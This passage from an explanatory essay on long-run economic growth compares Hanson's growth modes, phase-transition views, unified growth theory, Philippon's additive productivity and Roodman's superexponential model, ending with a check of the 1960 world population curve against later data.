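He therefore prefers a version with three modes and a different way of combining them. Two modes of size x and y produce

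(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is plain addition. A large value of a makes the faster mode take over abruptly, and a value near zero spreads the change over centuries. The best fit has a = 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farming having competed with hunting for land and labour, while farming and industry helped each other. The model again has eight constants: three sizes, three doubling times and two values of a.

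| Mode | Doubling time (four terms) | Largest from | Doubling time (three modes) | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The average error is 1.8% with four terms, 1.7% with three modes, and 10% with the best-fitting hyperbola, which becomes infinite in 2004. These are probably errors in the logarithm of output, because errors in output itself must be larger. A doubling time of 860 years means growth of 0.08% a year, about twice the rate of population growth between 1 and 1000 CE in Kremer's series.

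The hunting mode depends almost entirely on three population figures: 10,000 people in 2 million BCE, half a million in 750,000 BCE and 4 million in 10,000 BCE. Roodman found a probable error in the half-million estimate. If the true number was 9.65 million, population fell over the next 740,000 years, and steady exponential growth does not describe the period.

### The next mode

Hanson's description also points to faster growth. In the three-mode version, each new mode cut the doubling time by a factor of 144 to 246. Hanson counts three changes because he treats the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, as the mode before hunting. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a next mode in which the world economy doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

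The date is much less certain. If the industrial mode multiplied world output by as much as hunting or farming did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. If Hanson instead counts how many times each mode's own term doubled while that term was the largest, the next mode arrives in 2067 or 2075. The four-term version gives dates of 1963, 2032 and 2066, and doubling times from about 18 days to 4 years.

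In one illustration, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the annual growth rate by 6% of its previous value. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before. Hanson accepts that physical limits might prevent any of this.

He tested the method by refitting both versions to data up to 1900. The four-term version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold growth in his series. The version he prefers predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the industrial takeover in 2060 instead of 2020.

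Three past changes are too few to support a forecast as narrow as 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even if Hanson is right that each speed-up is a random draw from one fixed distribution, the fourth is equally likely to rank first, second, third or last among the four, so it has only a 50% chance of falling between the earlier extremes. Excluding the growth of brains, which isn't economic growth, leaves two past changes and lowers the chance to one in three. Both figures apply only if another change comes.

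Roodman argues that replacing a smooth curve with episodes doesn't remove the singularity. If the economy doubled every two weeks, it would complete eight or nine doublings within about four months. By the same reasoning, a still faster mode would follow, with a doubling time of a few hours. Each mode would last less than a hundredth as long as the one before, so infinitely many would fit into a finite time. In Hanson's figures, output grew by a factor of roughly 2^8 in each completed human mode, and the growth rate then rose by a factor of about 2^7.5. A smooth curve with B a little above 0.9 would produce the same average rise in the growth rate for that increase in output.

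### The industrial revolution as a one-off change

In an addendum to *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel defends what he calls the phase transition view, which holds that the economy went from slow to fast growth within a few centuries because some barrier to growth disappeared or some new feedback began. He finds this view vague and inelegant but leans towards it, partly because prominent economic historians such as Joel Mokyr and Robert Allen do.

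Garfinkel's case rests partly on where the industrial revolution happened. A very large share of the key inventions came from Britain. China was about as advanced and had roughly 30 times as many people, yet historians think it made hardly any technological progress in the same period. Factors other than size can also hold back growth in modern countries. South Korea's economy has grown perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, and the main difference is institutions. Garfinkel suggests that every country may have faced similar barriers before industrialisation.

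He adds that the sources of growth changed. Before people used fossil fuels on a large scale, nearly all their energy came from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned. Wind and water supplied some too, but nobody could store their power or move it far. This set a soft limit on the energy available per person.

In Garfinkel's summary, Allen links several of these changes. Expanding trade raised wages in England, which also had unusually cheap coal. Machines that burned coal to save labour were therefore profitable there but would have lost money elsewhere. Jobs in trade and manufacturing encouraged people to learn to read and calculate, which helped them improve the machines. Growth that had begun with trade could then continue through invention, and spread to other countries.

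But coal can't explain the whole acceleration. Garfinkel agrees with Christiano that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century, and attributes the faster growth between 1500 and 1800 to trade and American crops. Christiano replies that if growth had already sped up a great deal before the supposed tipping point, that earlier acceleration is what a forecaster most needs to understand.

The fact that Britain industrialised first isn't decisive either. Kremer's equation describes a world that shares ideas, so it can't be used to predict where they will first appear. Smooth acceleration also doesn't require industrialisation to happen at a fixed date. Garfinkel estimates that when Roodman restarts his model in 10,000 BCE, growth takes off before 1 CE in about a quarter of the runs.

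The economic historian Anton Howes, commenting on Garfinkel's essay, warns against reading too much into totals. Each invention gives a limited boost, which fades once everyone who can use it has adopted it. Many such boosts close together look like steady exponential growth. An invention's effect on total output also depends on the size of its industry, so even an astonishing advance in manufacturing would hardly have shown up in the mostly agricultural economy of 1300.

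### Theories that produce a transition

Several economists have built models in which a long stagnation gives way to modern growth without any outside event. Oded Galor and David Weil's *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000) is the best-known example of unified growth theory, which is meant to explain both periods with one set of equations. In the model, parents choose how many children to have and how much to educate each one. Education is valuable mainly when technology is changing, because educated people adapt to new methods more easily.

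1. At first the population is small and technology improves slowly, so education isn't worth its cost. Extra income goes into raising more children, and income per person stays near subsistence.
2. The growing population has more ideas, so technology improves a little faster in each generation.
3. Once technological progress passes a threshold, parents start to educate their children.
4. Educated people speed up progress, which makes education more valuable still. Growth accelerates sharply.
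5. Higher incomes at first allow larger families. Later, parents choose fewer children with more education, and population growth falls.

Hansen and Prescott (2002), in *Malthus to Solow*, get a similar history from two ways of producing the same good. The older technology needs land, labour and capital, and the newer one needs only labour and capital. Productivity in each grows at a steady rate that the economists feed into the model. Firms begin to use the newer technology when

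A > (r/θ)^θ × (w/(1−θ))^(1−θ)

Here A is the productivity of the newer technology, r is the cost of renting capital, w is the wage, and θ is capital's share of the newer technology's output. The right-hand side is the productivity at which a firm just covers its costs.

For a long time A stays below the break-even level. People farm, population growth absorbs every improvement, and wages stay flat. Once A rises past that level, workers and capital begin to move out of the land-based technology. Most production then no longer depends on land, so population growth stops absorbing the gains and income per person rises. In the long run the economy grows exponentially. Hansen and Prescott conclude that the transition is inevitable as long as productivity keeps growing.

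Charles Jones (2001), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, combines population feedback with changing institutions. His model uses the equation for ideas that Kremer adapted, but only people who work on ideas count as researchers. Property rights determine what share of output goes to inventors, which determines how many people become researchers. More people produce more ideas, which in turn support a larger population. Extra consumption makes the population grow faster while incomes are low, but people choose to have fewer children when incomes are high.

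Jones simulates this economy over thousands of years and finds that a rise in the share of output that inventors received contributed most to the transition. Garfinkel cites the model as combining the two views, because its feedback operates throughout history but the timing of modern growth depends heavily on institutions.

A sharp transition is compatible with Kremer's idea that population drives invention, because in Galor and Weil's model slow population growth eventually sets off the rapid change. In Hansen and Prescott's model, the size of the economy has no effect on technology, yet growth still speeds up. Total output could follow much the same path in both models, so we can't tell from its history which mechanism was at work.

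These models explain only one transition. Roodman says he has seen no compact set of equations in which the current state of the economy produces repeated jumps. Hanson's sum depends only on the date. Taken literally, it implies that a tiny industrial economy has existed for two million years. If that economy doubled every 15 years and became the largest component in 1903, then around 1450 it was a billionth of its 1903 size, less than a few people produce. Day and Walter, in *Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, do model an economy that can switch between phases or collapse, depending on its population, technology and social infrastructure.

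### Philippon's additive growth

Hanson and Hansen and Prescott all assume that growth within a phase is exponential. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, disputes this for total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital don't explain. He compares exponential growth with a rule under which productivity, A, rises by the same amount b every year:

A(t + τ) = A(t) + bτ

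If American productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since then. That was growth of 2.5% at first, but only 1% sixty years later, when productivity had reached 2.5. A constant yearly increase therefore predicts the slowdown in percentage growth that puzzles many economists.

Philippon tested both rules by forecasting productivity from earlier data. For the United States between 1947 and 2019, the typical error in forecasts 20 years ahead was 6.9% of average productivity with the additive rule and 11.2% with the exponential rule. Across 23 countries since 1890, errors were 30% to 60% larger with the exponential rule than with the additive one.

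For the centuries before 1930, he estimates productivity at the frontier by raising British income per person to the power 2/3. He calls the assumptions behind this estimate heroic. From 1930 he uses American productivity. The series is flat until 1650 and then follows three straight lines, one after another. The percentage rates below follow from his figures, with productivity in 1930 set to 1.

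| Period | Productivity, start to end | Added per year | Growth rate, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.35% to 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.0046 | 0.9% to 0.5% |
| 1930–2019 | 1 to almost 5 | 0.042 | 4.2% to 0.9% |

The percentage growth rate declines during each period, so all the acceleration happens at the breaks. Philippon connects the last two breaks to new general-purpose technologies, especially electricity around 1930. The break in 1650 is harder to explain, though it is close in time to the switch that Yakovenko finds in world population. People in Britain may have begun to work longer hours, which would appear as higher productivity in the proxy.

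Additive growth in productivity doesn't rule out superexponential growth in output. In Kremer's general equation, if each researcher adds a fixed amount to productivity (φ = 0), B is still about two-thirds, as long as population rises with output. Philippon suggests that φ is zero, which follows only if research effort stays constant. Research effort has risen, so constant additions imply a φ below zero and a smaller B.

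The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* accepts the evidence for the twentieth century but finds the long-run account incomplete. Philippon suggested that breaks arrive at random, with a chance of about 0.5% to 1% a year. The long-run record seems to require breaks that come closer together over time, which a constant rate wouldn't produce. He also offers no rule for how large the breaks should be.

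*Report likelihood ratios* criticises the statistics. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the data are under one model than under another. For American productivity since 1954, the simple comparison favours additive growth by about 50 to 1. Most of that advantage arises because yearly growth rates became less volatile, which the additive model produces automatically. Adding a constant for falling volatility to both models reduces the ratio to 1.56, which would move someone from 50% to 61% confidence in additive growth.

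The same essay counts 11 constants in Philippon's long-run British model, against two for plain exponential growth. When the exponential model gets the same breaks and the same number of constants, the data favour it by a factor of 3,742. The essay warns that the fitting program may not have found the best version of either model, so the exact factor means little. Similarly, in a simulation described in the comments on *Is growth linear, not exponential?*, two straight lines joined at a break consistently fit 133 years of data better than an exponential curve, even though the true process was exponential.

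In a later study, *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) answer part of this criticism. They calculate how probable each model made the observed American productivity ten years ahead. They start with 90% confidence in exponential growth and end with almost complete confidence in additive growth. The data before 1960 are inconclusive, and the result holds when both models are allowed the same number of breaks. In the main comparison, however, random shocks have a constant absolute size in the additive model and a constant percentage size in the exponential one, so falling volatility may explain part of the additive model's advantage. Callum Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't reject a curve that bends upwards more gently than an exponential. Their data begin in 1890, too late to test the breaks of 1650 and 1830.

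### Choosing between the descriptions

Christiano, commenting on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, objects that a series of exponentials has too many adjustable constants. Each extra constant could take many values, which makes any particular version of the model less likely before looking at the data. He found that two unrelated exponentials joined together often fitted artificial histories from smoothly accelerating models with random shocks. He also thinks that three exponentials are a terrible fit for the period after 1500, which has the most reliable data.

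Hanson's results partly support Christiano. Three plain exponentials did fit badly, and his preferred version repairs the fit by making the industrial transition extremely gradual. His fitted constants imply these growth rates for world output:

| Year | Growth per year in Hanson's three-mode version |
|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.13% |
| 1600 | 0.2% |
| 1700 | 0.5% |
| 1800 | 1.1% |
| 1900 | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 5.0% |
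| 2020 | 5.5% |

In Hanson's model, growth accelerates continuously for five centuries, so over this period the separate modes look much like a smooth curve. The model's growth rate for 2020 is nearly twice the actual rate of about 3%. Christiano notes that the recent slowdown is evidence against both Hanson's modes and smooth acceleration.

Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting a few centuries needn't look like the sum of two exponentials, especially since industry spread unevenly around the world. A poor fit after 1500 is therefore stronger evidence against Hanson's formula than against the idea of a single transition. The drawback is that a transition of unspecified shape can fit almost any data.

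They disagree mainly about how much to trust historical knowledge. Garfinkel lists differences between farming and industrial societies in energy, transport, education, finance, law, organised research and attitudes to commerce. He would be surprised if one equation with fixed constants described both. Another commenter agrees that knowledge of particular causes can easily outweigh the drawback of a few extra constants.

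Christiano thinks the long list weakens the case. If many separate things drive growth and each changes at its own time, total growth should speed up gradually. A sudden change requires a reason for them to change together. He accepts such a reason for the start of farming, when the food people grew overtook the food they found, but he thinks historians have too many explanations for the rise of industry and no compelling one. Garfinkel replies that the changes did come close together and that accounts like Allen's explain some of the links. He considers a single transition and noisy smooth acceleration about equally plausible.

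Hanson's growth modes fit better than his hyperbola by more than their six extra constants alone can explain. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a standard penalty for complexity, six extra constants are worth including with 54 data points if they cut the sum of squared errors by about 36%. An average error of 1.8% instead of 10% suggests a cut of about 97%. The criterion assumes independent errors, whereas Hanson's come in waves of 500 to 1,500 years, but the modes would still be favored after a substantial correction.

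However, a hyperbola that doesn't allow for lasting shocks is a weak basis for comparison. Roodman's four-parameter model allows for them, but he tested it only against a constant average growth rate. In 2020 he wrote that Kremer's was the only earlier work he had found with a properly specified statistical model, so most claims that one description fits better than another did not rest on an agreed measure of fit. A fair test would add accumulating shocks to the stepped model too, and compare how probable each model makes the same data. Christiano predicts, but has not shown, that Roodman's model would do better in such a test on the Chinese population series, even with fewer constants.

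## Superexponential growth in standard growth theory

Even a fair comparison of fit would not explain why growth should depend on size. Roodman believes that economics already does, and describes superexponential growth as "rooted in conventional economic theory", provided the theory lets people invest in technology as they invest in machines. If he is right, extending the curve into the future has a basis in theory. He contrasts his equation with an early model of the coronavirus epidemic, which critics attacked for extending a curve without representing how the virus spread.

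### Solow's steady growth

The conventional theory starts with a model that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s. In a simple version, output Y depends on technology A, capital K (machines and buildings) and labour L:

Y = A K^0.3 L^0.7

People save a fixed share of output and turn it into new capital, while a fixed share of existing capital wears out each year. Labour and technology grow at rates the economist chooses.

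Capital has diminishing returns, since doubling it without adding workers raises output by only 23%. Suppose people start to save more. Capital grows faster for a while, but output doesn't keep up. New investment therefore shrinks in relation to the capital stock, and replacing worn-out machines takes up more of it. Growth slows until capital and output are growing at the same rate:

output growth = labour growth + technology growth / 0.7

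In Solow's model, if labour and technology each grow by 1% a year, output grows by about 2.4% a year. If both stop growing, so does output. Higher saving leaves the economy permanently richer but doesn't change its long-run growth rate. Growth is steady because Solow assumed steady growth rates for labour and technology.

Roodman sees two advantages in that choice. It left the causes of invention for later research, and it matched the fairly stable growth of industrial countries over the previous century. But it implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast its technology improves, even though richer societies spend more on research.

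### Adding technology to the loop

Roodman drops this restriction in an example with four inputs: labour, capital, human capital (people's skills and education) and technology. Each starts at 1 unit, and output is also 1. In every generation, each input grows by an amount equal to output. Doubling the first three inputs doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again.

| Generation | Each of the four inputs | Output | Output if technology stays at 1 |
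|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 8 |

If technology stays at 1, output doubles every generation, which is exponential growth. With investment in technology, output grows by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49.

Roodman adds that output couldn't accelerate like this if technology grew at a fixed rate. In his example, a fixed rate would keep output from becoming infinite, but output would still accelerate. If technology rose by 10% a generation, output would be multiplied by 2.2, then 2.3, then 2.4, because the other three inputs would still grow with output. Growth is steady in Solow's model because labour, like technology, grows at a rate that doesn't depend on output.

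The example treats technology differently from the other inputs because many people can use an idea at once. Charles Jones (2021) explains the consequence in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* with a thought experiment based on Paul Romer's Nobel Prize-winning work. A company can double a factory's output by building an identical factory on identical land, with the same number of workers and machines, and it can reuse the blueprint. If it doubles these physical inputs and also improves the blueprint, output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

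The example also gives a value for B. If each input is x, output is x² and each input grows by x² per generation. Treating this as continuous growth gives

dY/dt = 2x × x² = 2 Y^1.5

so B is 0.5, close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimates from history. Simple assumptions about reinvestment can therefore produce roughly the right amount of acceleration.

The step from generations to continuous growth matters, though, because output in the table stays finite however many generations pass. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper about AI systems that improve AI, Ord (2026) shows that a feedback loop can reach infinity in finite time only if the time for one trip around the loop shrinks towards zero. Roodman also recognises that real innovations take time to spread and that such delays prevent infinite output, although output can still become enormous.

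### The condition for instability

In his technical paper, Roodman turns the example into a general model. Output is the product of all the inputs, each raised to its own power α. Every input follows the same rule:

dyᵢ/dt = sᵢ A^(φᵢ) Y + δᵢ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the amount of an input and sᵢ is the rate at which output turns into more of it. The exponent φᵢ measures how technology affects that investment, and a positive value means better technology makes it more productive. The last term is usually negative and represents deaths, worn-out machines and forgotten skills.

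Roodman illustrates the model with these values:

| Input | Exponent in output (α) | Investment rate (s) | Effect of technology (φ) | Lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 1 | 0.025 | −0.5 | 0.1% |
| Capital | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0 | 3% |
| Population | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 2% |
| Human capital | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Natural resources | 0.1 | none | none | none |

The −0.5 for technology means each invention makes the next one harder. The −0.1 for population roughly represents parents having fewer children as technology advances, and the 0.1 for human capital represents greater investment in each child's education.

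An economy in this model can stand still if investment exactly replaces what it loses. Roodman asks whether it would return to that state after a small disturbance. If the losses are all positive, it won't when

Σαᵢφᵢ + (1 − φ)(Σαᵢ − 1) > 0

The sums cover every input that responds to output, including technology, and φ without a subscript is technology's own value. Σαᵢ is the percentage by which output rises when all these inputs rise by 1%. It is 1.9 in the example, and anything above 1 means increasing returns. Σαᵢφᵢ is the effect of technology on investment, with more weight on the inputs that matter more for output. The values for population and human capital cancel, leaving −0.5. The left-hand side is therefore

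−0.5 + 1.5 × 0.9 = 0.85

so the economy is unstable. After a small push upwards, investment exceeds losses, and the extra output pays for still more investment. After a small push downwards, the economy keeps shrinking. Typically, the inputs either become infinite in finite time or decay towards zero.

In two simulations, a small difference in starting inputs determines whether the economy takes off. Both start with a population of 1, but the other three inputs each start at 0.03117 in the first run and 0.03107 in the second. In the first run, population falls because the economy can't support so many people, and after about 500 years the economy almost stops changing. Growth eventually returns, and output becomes infinite around 1800. In the second run, losses outweigh investment and the economy never takes off.

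Roodman picked the higher starting value so that takeoff would come around 1800. The resulting long stagnation followed by rapid growth resembles history, but it depends on the economy starting extremely close to the line between takeoff and decline. The model shows that one set of rules can produce both periods, though it doesn't explain why the real economy should have started so near that line.

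### How many inputs reduce to one equation

Roodman's single-variable equation can represent several inputs because they all become infinite at the same time. An input that lags behind is small compared with the output invested in it, so it grows faster in percentage terms until it catches up. The amounts of the inputs then settle into fixed relationships, so the others can be calculated from any one of them.

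A simplified case shows the steps. Combine capital, labour and skills into one input X with constant returns, so that Y = AX. Ignoring losses and constant multipliers,

dX/dt = Y and dA/dt = A^φ Y

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dA/dX = A^φ. If φ is below 1, then X becomes proportional to A^(1−φ) once both are large. Output, the product of A and X, is then proportional to A^(2−φ). The growth rate of X is Y/X, which equals A, and output grows at a rate proportional to this. Writing A in terms of Y gives

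growth rate of output = constant × Y^(1/(2−φ))

This is the superexponential equation, with B = 1/(2 − φ).

With Roodman's estimate of B, 0.552, the formula gives a φ of about 0.19. He uses a slightly different approximation, φ ≈ 2B − 1/(2B), which gives 0.20 with a standard error of 0.18. A value near zero means a given amount of output, invested in research, adds about as much to technology in an advanced economy as in a primitive one. Roodman concludes that inventions have not clearly become harder or easier over the long run.

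### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Modern data suggest a very different value. In Romer's 1990 model, the growth rate of ideas is proportional to the number of researchers, so doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate. Romer recognised that a growing stock of knowledge might make discovery harder, but saw no evidence of this in recent history. Since then, the number of researchers has increased greatly, while productivity growth in the United States has stayed level or fallen.

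In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured this gap for the whole economy and for particular industries, products and firms. In their best-known example, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Jones summarises such results with a parameter β, using the equation

growth rate of technology = R^λ A^(−β)

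where R is the number of researchers. This is the equation for ideas that Kremer adapted, with λ in place of ψ and β in place of 1 − φ. If researchers don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), β is about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the American economy. To keep technology growing at the same percentage rate each time it doubles, chipmakers need about 15% more researchers, while the economy as a whole needs eight times as many. The chip figure is low because density improved so enormously for an 18-fold increase in research.

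Bloom and colleagues treated people as the input to research when they estimated φ at −2.1. Roodman's model uses output as the input instead, so he recalculated φ. Bloom and colleagues had divided research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which roughly measures how many researchers the money could hire. Roodman divided it by consumer prices. Wages rose faster than prices, so research input rose more on his measure and looks less productive, which lowers φ to −3.0. At that value, each doubling of technology cuts the improvement from a given research budget to an eighth.

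Output would still explode in Roodman's example. With φ = −3, the left-hand side of the instability condition is

−3 + 4 × 0.9 = 0.6

and it reaches zero only at φ = −9. Each invention makes the next one harder, but it also raises the output available for research.

The threshold of −9 depends heavily on the small exponent on natural resources, 0.1. If the exponent were one-quarter, the threshold would be −3, and at one-third it would be −2. With land's share at one-third, Kremer's model already gave almost exactly exponential growth at φ = −2.1.

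Growth can also accelerate slowly even when the condition is satisfied. With φ = −3 and the other values in Roodman's example, B is about 0.13 as the economy approaches infinity. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 9%, compared with 46% when B is 0.55. If growth starts at 3.1% a year, output becomes infinite after about 250 years instead of 59.

Newer research disputes the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked patents to American firms in every private industry from 1977 to 2021. Research spending in their data tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, the same gap that Bloom and colleagues found. But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose. A firm that increased its research spending by 10% typically obtained about 2.6% more patents at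 the start of the period and about 4.8% more by the 2010s.

Firms with more new patents also grew faster, and this link didn't weaken. Fort and colleagues conclude that growth has slowed for some other reason, possibly because firms gain less from each other's ideas. They caution that patents cover only some ideas. Among publicly traded firms, the number of patents per research dollar did fall, though measures of patent quality per dollar rose.

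Roodman's φ combines the difficulty of finding ideas with the effect of ideas on productivity, so a fall in either would lower it. The distinction matters more for predicting the future. If regulation or weaker competition held back growth, the value of −3 describes a particular period and doesn't show how technology depends on its own level. Fort and colleagues also point out that Bloom and colleagues can always match the data by choosing a different β for each sector or period, which is hard to reconcile with an equation that has one fixed β.

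### Jones's model and the growth of population

Jones's equation can also produce steady growth. Suppose a fixed share of the population works in research and the population grows at a constant rate n. Technology can grow steadily only if the growing number of researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research. This requires

technology growth = λn/β

Economists call this theory semi-endogenous because research produces technology inside the model, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which is set outside it. With λ = 1, β = 3 and population growth of 1% a year, technology grows by about 0.33% a year. Moving more people into research temporarily speeds up growth and raises the level of technology, but doesn't change the long-run rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) gets the same result in a model closer to Solow's.

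The outcome is different if population growth isn't constant:

- If the number of researchers stays constant, progress slows towards zero. With β = 3 and initial growth of 1% a year, technology takes about 230 years to double, and by then it is growing by only an eighth of 1% a year.
- If extra output leads to enough extra people, and therefore researchers, growth accelerates as in Kremer's model.

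Roodman's model can also produce steady growth if some inputs stop responding to output. The next table uses the exponents from his example and leaves out the small effects of technology on births and education.

| Inputs that respond to output | Growth accelerates if φ is above |
|---|---|
| Technology, capital, human capital and population | −9 |
| Technology, capital and human capital | −1.5 |
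| Technology and capital | −0.4 |
| Technology only | 0 |

At φ = −3, growth accelerates only in the first case. If population instead grows by 1% a year regardless of output, while technology, capital and human capital still respond, output growth settles at 2% a year. Investment in technology alone is therefore not enough to justify Roodman's claim. At the modern estimate of research productivity, population must also respond to output, but rising incomes no longer lead to larger families in most of the world.

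This limits how well the theory applies to the present more than to the distant past, when extra food did allow more people to survive. Something else could also take the place of population growth. Jones mentions that AI could replace people as researchers.

Better education is a less promising substitute. Jones accepts that education makes researchers more productive, but a fixed number of years of schooling gives only a one-time gain. For education to keep growth going forever, a child whose parents had twice as much human capital would have to learn twice as much in each hour in school. He sees essentially no evidence for that.

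### The knife-edge argument

Roodman considers acceleration easier to explain than steady growth. When every input responds to output, steady positive growth requires the left-hand side of his instability condition to be exactly zero. In his example, φ would have to be exactly −9. Economists call this a knife-edge condition because even the slightest change in a parameter changes the long-run result.

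Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, used this kind of argument against some of the growth models that followed his own. They assumed constant returns to capital, so that capital K grows according to

dK/dt = s K^a

with a exactly equal to 1. If a is slightly higher, capital becomes infinite in finite time, and if it is slightly lower, growth slows towards zero. Solow considered the assumption too fragile to build a theory on. He preferred a real theory of innovation, although he suspected that the existing ones were too mechanical. His criticism applies to explosive models as well. According to Roodman, Solow once joked that a quantity passing every bound eventually was one thing, but passing any stated bound before Christmas was quite another.

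Jones defends a similar assumption about population. He argues that people, like cells, in a sense reproduce in proportion to their number, so a population naturally tends to grow exponentially. Research and education, he says, have no comparable reason to grow at a constant rate. Proportional reproduction explains why births rise with the number of potential parents, but not why each person should have the same number of children in every generation. Jones notes that bacteria keep doubling only while they have enough nutrients. Roodman replies that population growth in the United States fell to about a quarter of its former rate between the 1820s and the 2010s, while incomes kept growing at a similar pace.

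That steady growth is the main evidence against giving the knife-edge argument too much weight. American income per person has grown by around 2% a year for about 150 years, but a parameter only has to be close to the knife-edge value to produce a record of this length. In the equation for capital above, if growth starts at 3% a year, after a century it would be 3.5% with a at 1.05 and 2.6% with a at 0.95. Historians would find it hard to tell either path from steady growth, although capital becomes infinite after about 670 years on the first path and its growth slows forever on the second.

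Neither Roodman nor Jones fully explains the steadiness. Roodman leaves open whether it is only a pause in the acceleration. Jones attributes only about 20% of American growth since 1950 to population growth. He attributes the rest to better education, better use of talent and other resources, and a rising share of people in research. None of these gains can continue indefinitely. In his account, the growth rate stayed nearly constant because several temporary gains happened to add up to about the same total.

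Dalgaard and Kreiner argue that the knife-edge criticism of the earlier innovation models, in which growth can continue after population stops growing, is unwarranted. Groth, in *Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth*, argues that economists should consider regular patterns besides exponential growth, and uses Jones's model with a constant population as an illustration. But Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, finds that requiring any particular regular pattern, such as logistic growth, also imposes at least one knife-edge condition. An exact B of 1 is just as special as exponential growth, but the claim that B is above zero avoids this objection because it allows a range of values.

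It still depends on the form of the equation. Ord points out that economists usually make growth depend on a power of size and then treat exponential growth as one improbable value of the exponent. If size y grows by f(y) per year, the time it takes to become infinite is

∫ dy/f(y), from the current size to infinity

If dy/dt = f(y), then y reaches infinity in finite time when f(y) = y^(1+B) and B is above zero, but takes infinite time under double exponential growth, where f(y) is y times its logarithm. If we consider only powers of y, the double exponential seems to occupy an impossibly narrow gap between exponential growth and a singularity. Ord replies that nobody knows that growth in nature follows a power, so the gap seems narrow mostly because of the choice of equation.

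### What the theory assumes about production and investment

Even when every input responds to output, Roodman's result depends on how his model combines the inputs. It uses Cobb-Douglas production, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies them together. A 1% rise in capital therefore always raises output by 0.3%, however scarce the other inputs are. Even with natural resources fixed, technology and the other inputs can raise output without limit. If each unit of output instead required some minimum amount of energy, a fixed energy supply would cap output. Roodman accepts that physics imposes a cap in practice, because the economy depends on energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

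Investment rates are also fixed, apart from the effect of technology. In an economy about to grow many times richer, people might save less because they expected to be wealthy soon, or more because returns on investment were high. Roodman acknowledges that his model includes no such decisions. Fixed rates matter little when an economy is settling into steady growth, but they are harder to defend when it is changing radically. In his example, population becomes infinite along with output, because the model reduces births only slightly as technology improves.

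A small change to the model makes output collapse instead of exploding. Roodman lets natural resources renew by 0.1% a year, while economic activity uses them up in proportion to output. At first, the growing resources bring takeoff forward by about a thousand years. Output then consumes them faster than they renew, and both fall towards zero. He regards this as a demonstration rather than a forecast, since people would probably respond to the shortage. It shows that growth in a model can accelerate for centuries without output reaching infinity.

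The theory is flexible enough to explain the historical curve, but it provides little independent evidence for it. Under the formula B = 1/(2 − φ), every B between 0 and 1 corresponds to some value of φ, so the theory could have fit a B of 0.2 or 0.9 as easily as 0.55. The formula also describes an economy close to explosion, but most of Roodman's data come from millennia when population growth kept incomes near subsistence. In Kremer's model of those conditions, a B of 0.55 implies a φ of −0.35 if land's share of output is one-third, and −3.5 if it is one-tenth. The historical estimate of φ can therefore be far from the modern estimate of −3 or close to it, depending on land's share, which economists have to assume for most of the period.

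## How the models have done since 1960

Because the theory can accommodate almost any value of B, a better test of the fitted curves is data that arrived after their constants were set. The longest such test is of the 1960 population curve by von Foerster and colleagues, which rises to infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed.

### Population against the 1960 curve

The table compares the curve with the population figures in Roodman's series. On the curve, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left. The actual rate is an average over the four years around each date, except for 2019, which uses the last two years of the series.

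| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error of the curve | Growth per year on the curve | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 | 3.3 | −10% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | −12% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | −7% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 | +1% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | +13% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | +59% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
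| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 | +205% | 12.6% | 1.1% |

For three decades the curve underestimated world population. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two updates that *Science* published in those years: James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* (1975) and Umpleby's own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* (1987). In the 1970s and 1980s the equation was more accurate than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

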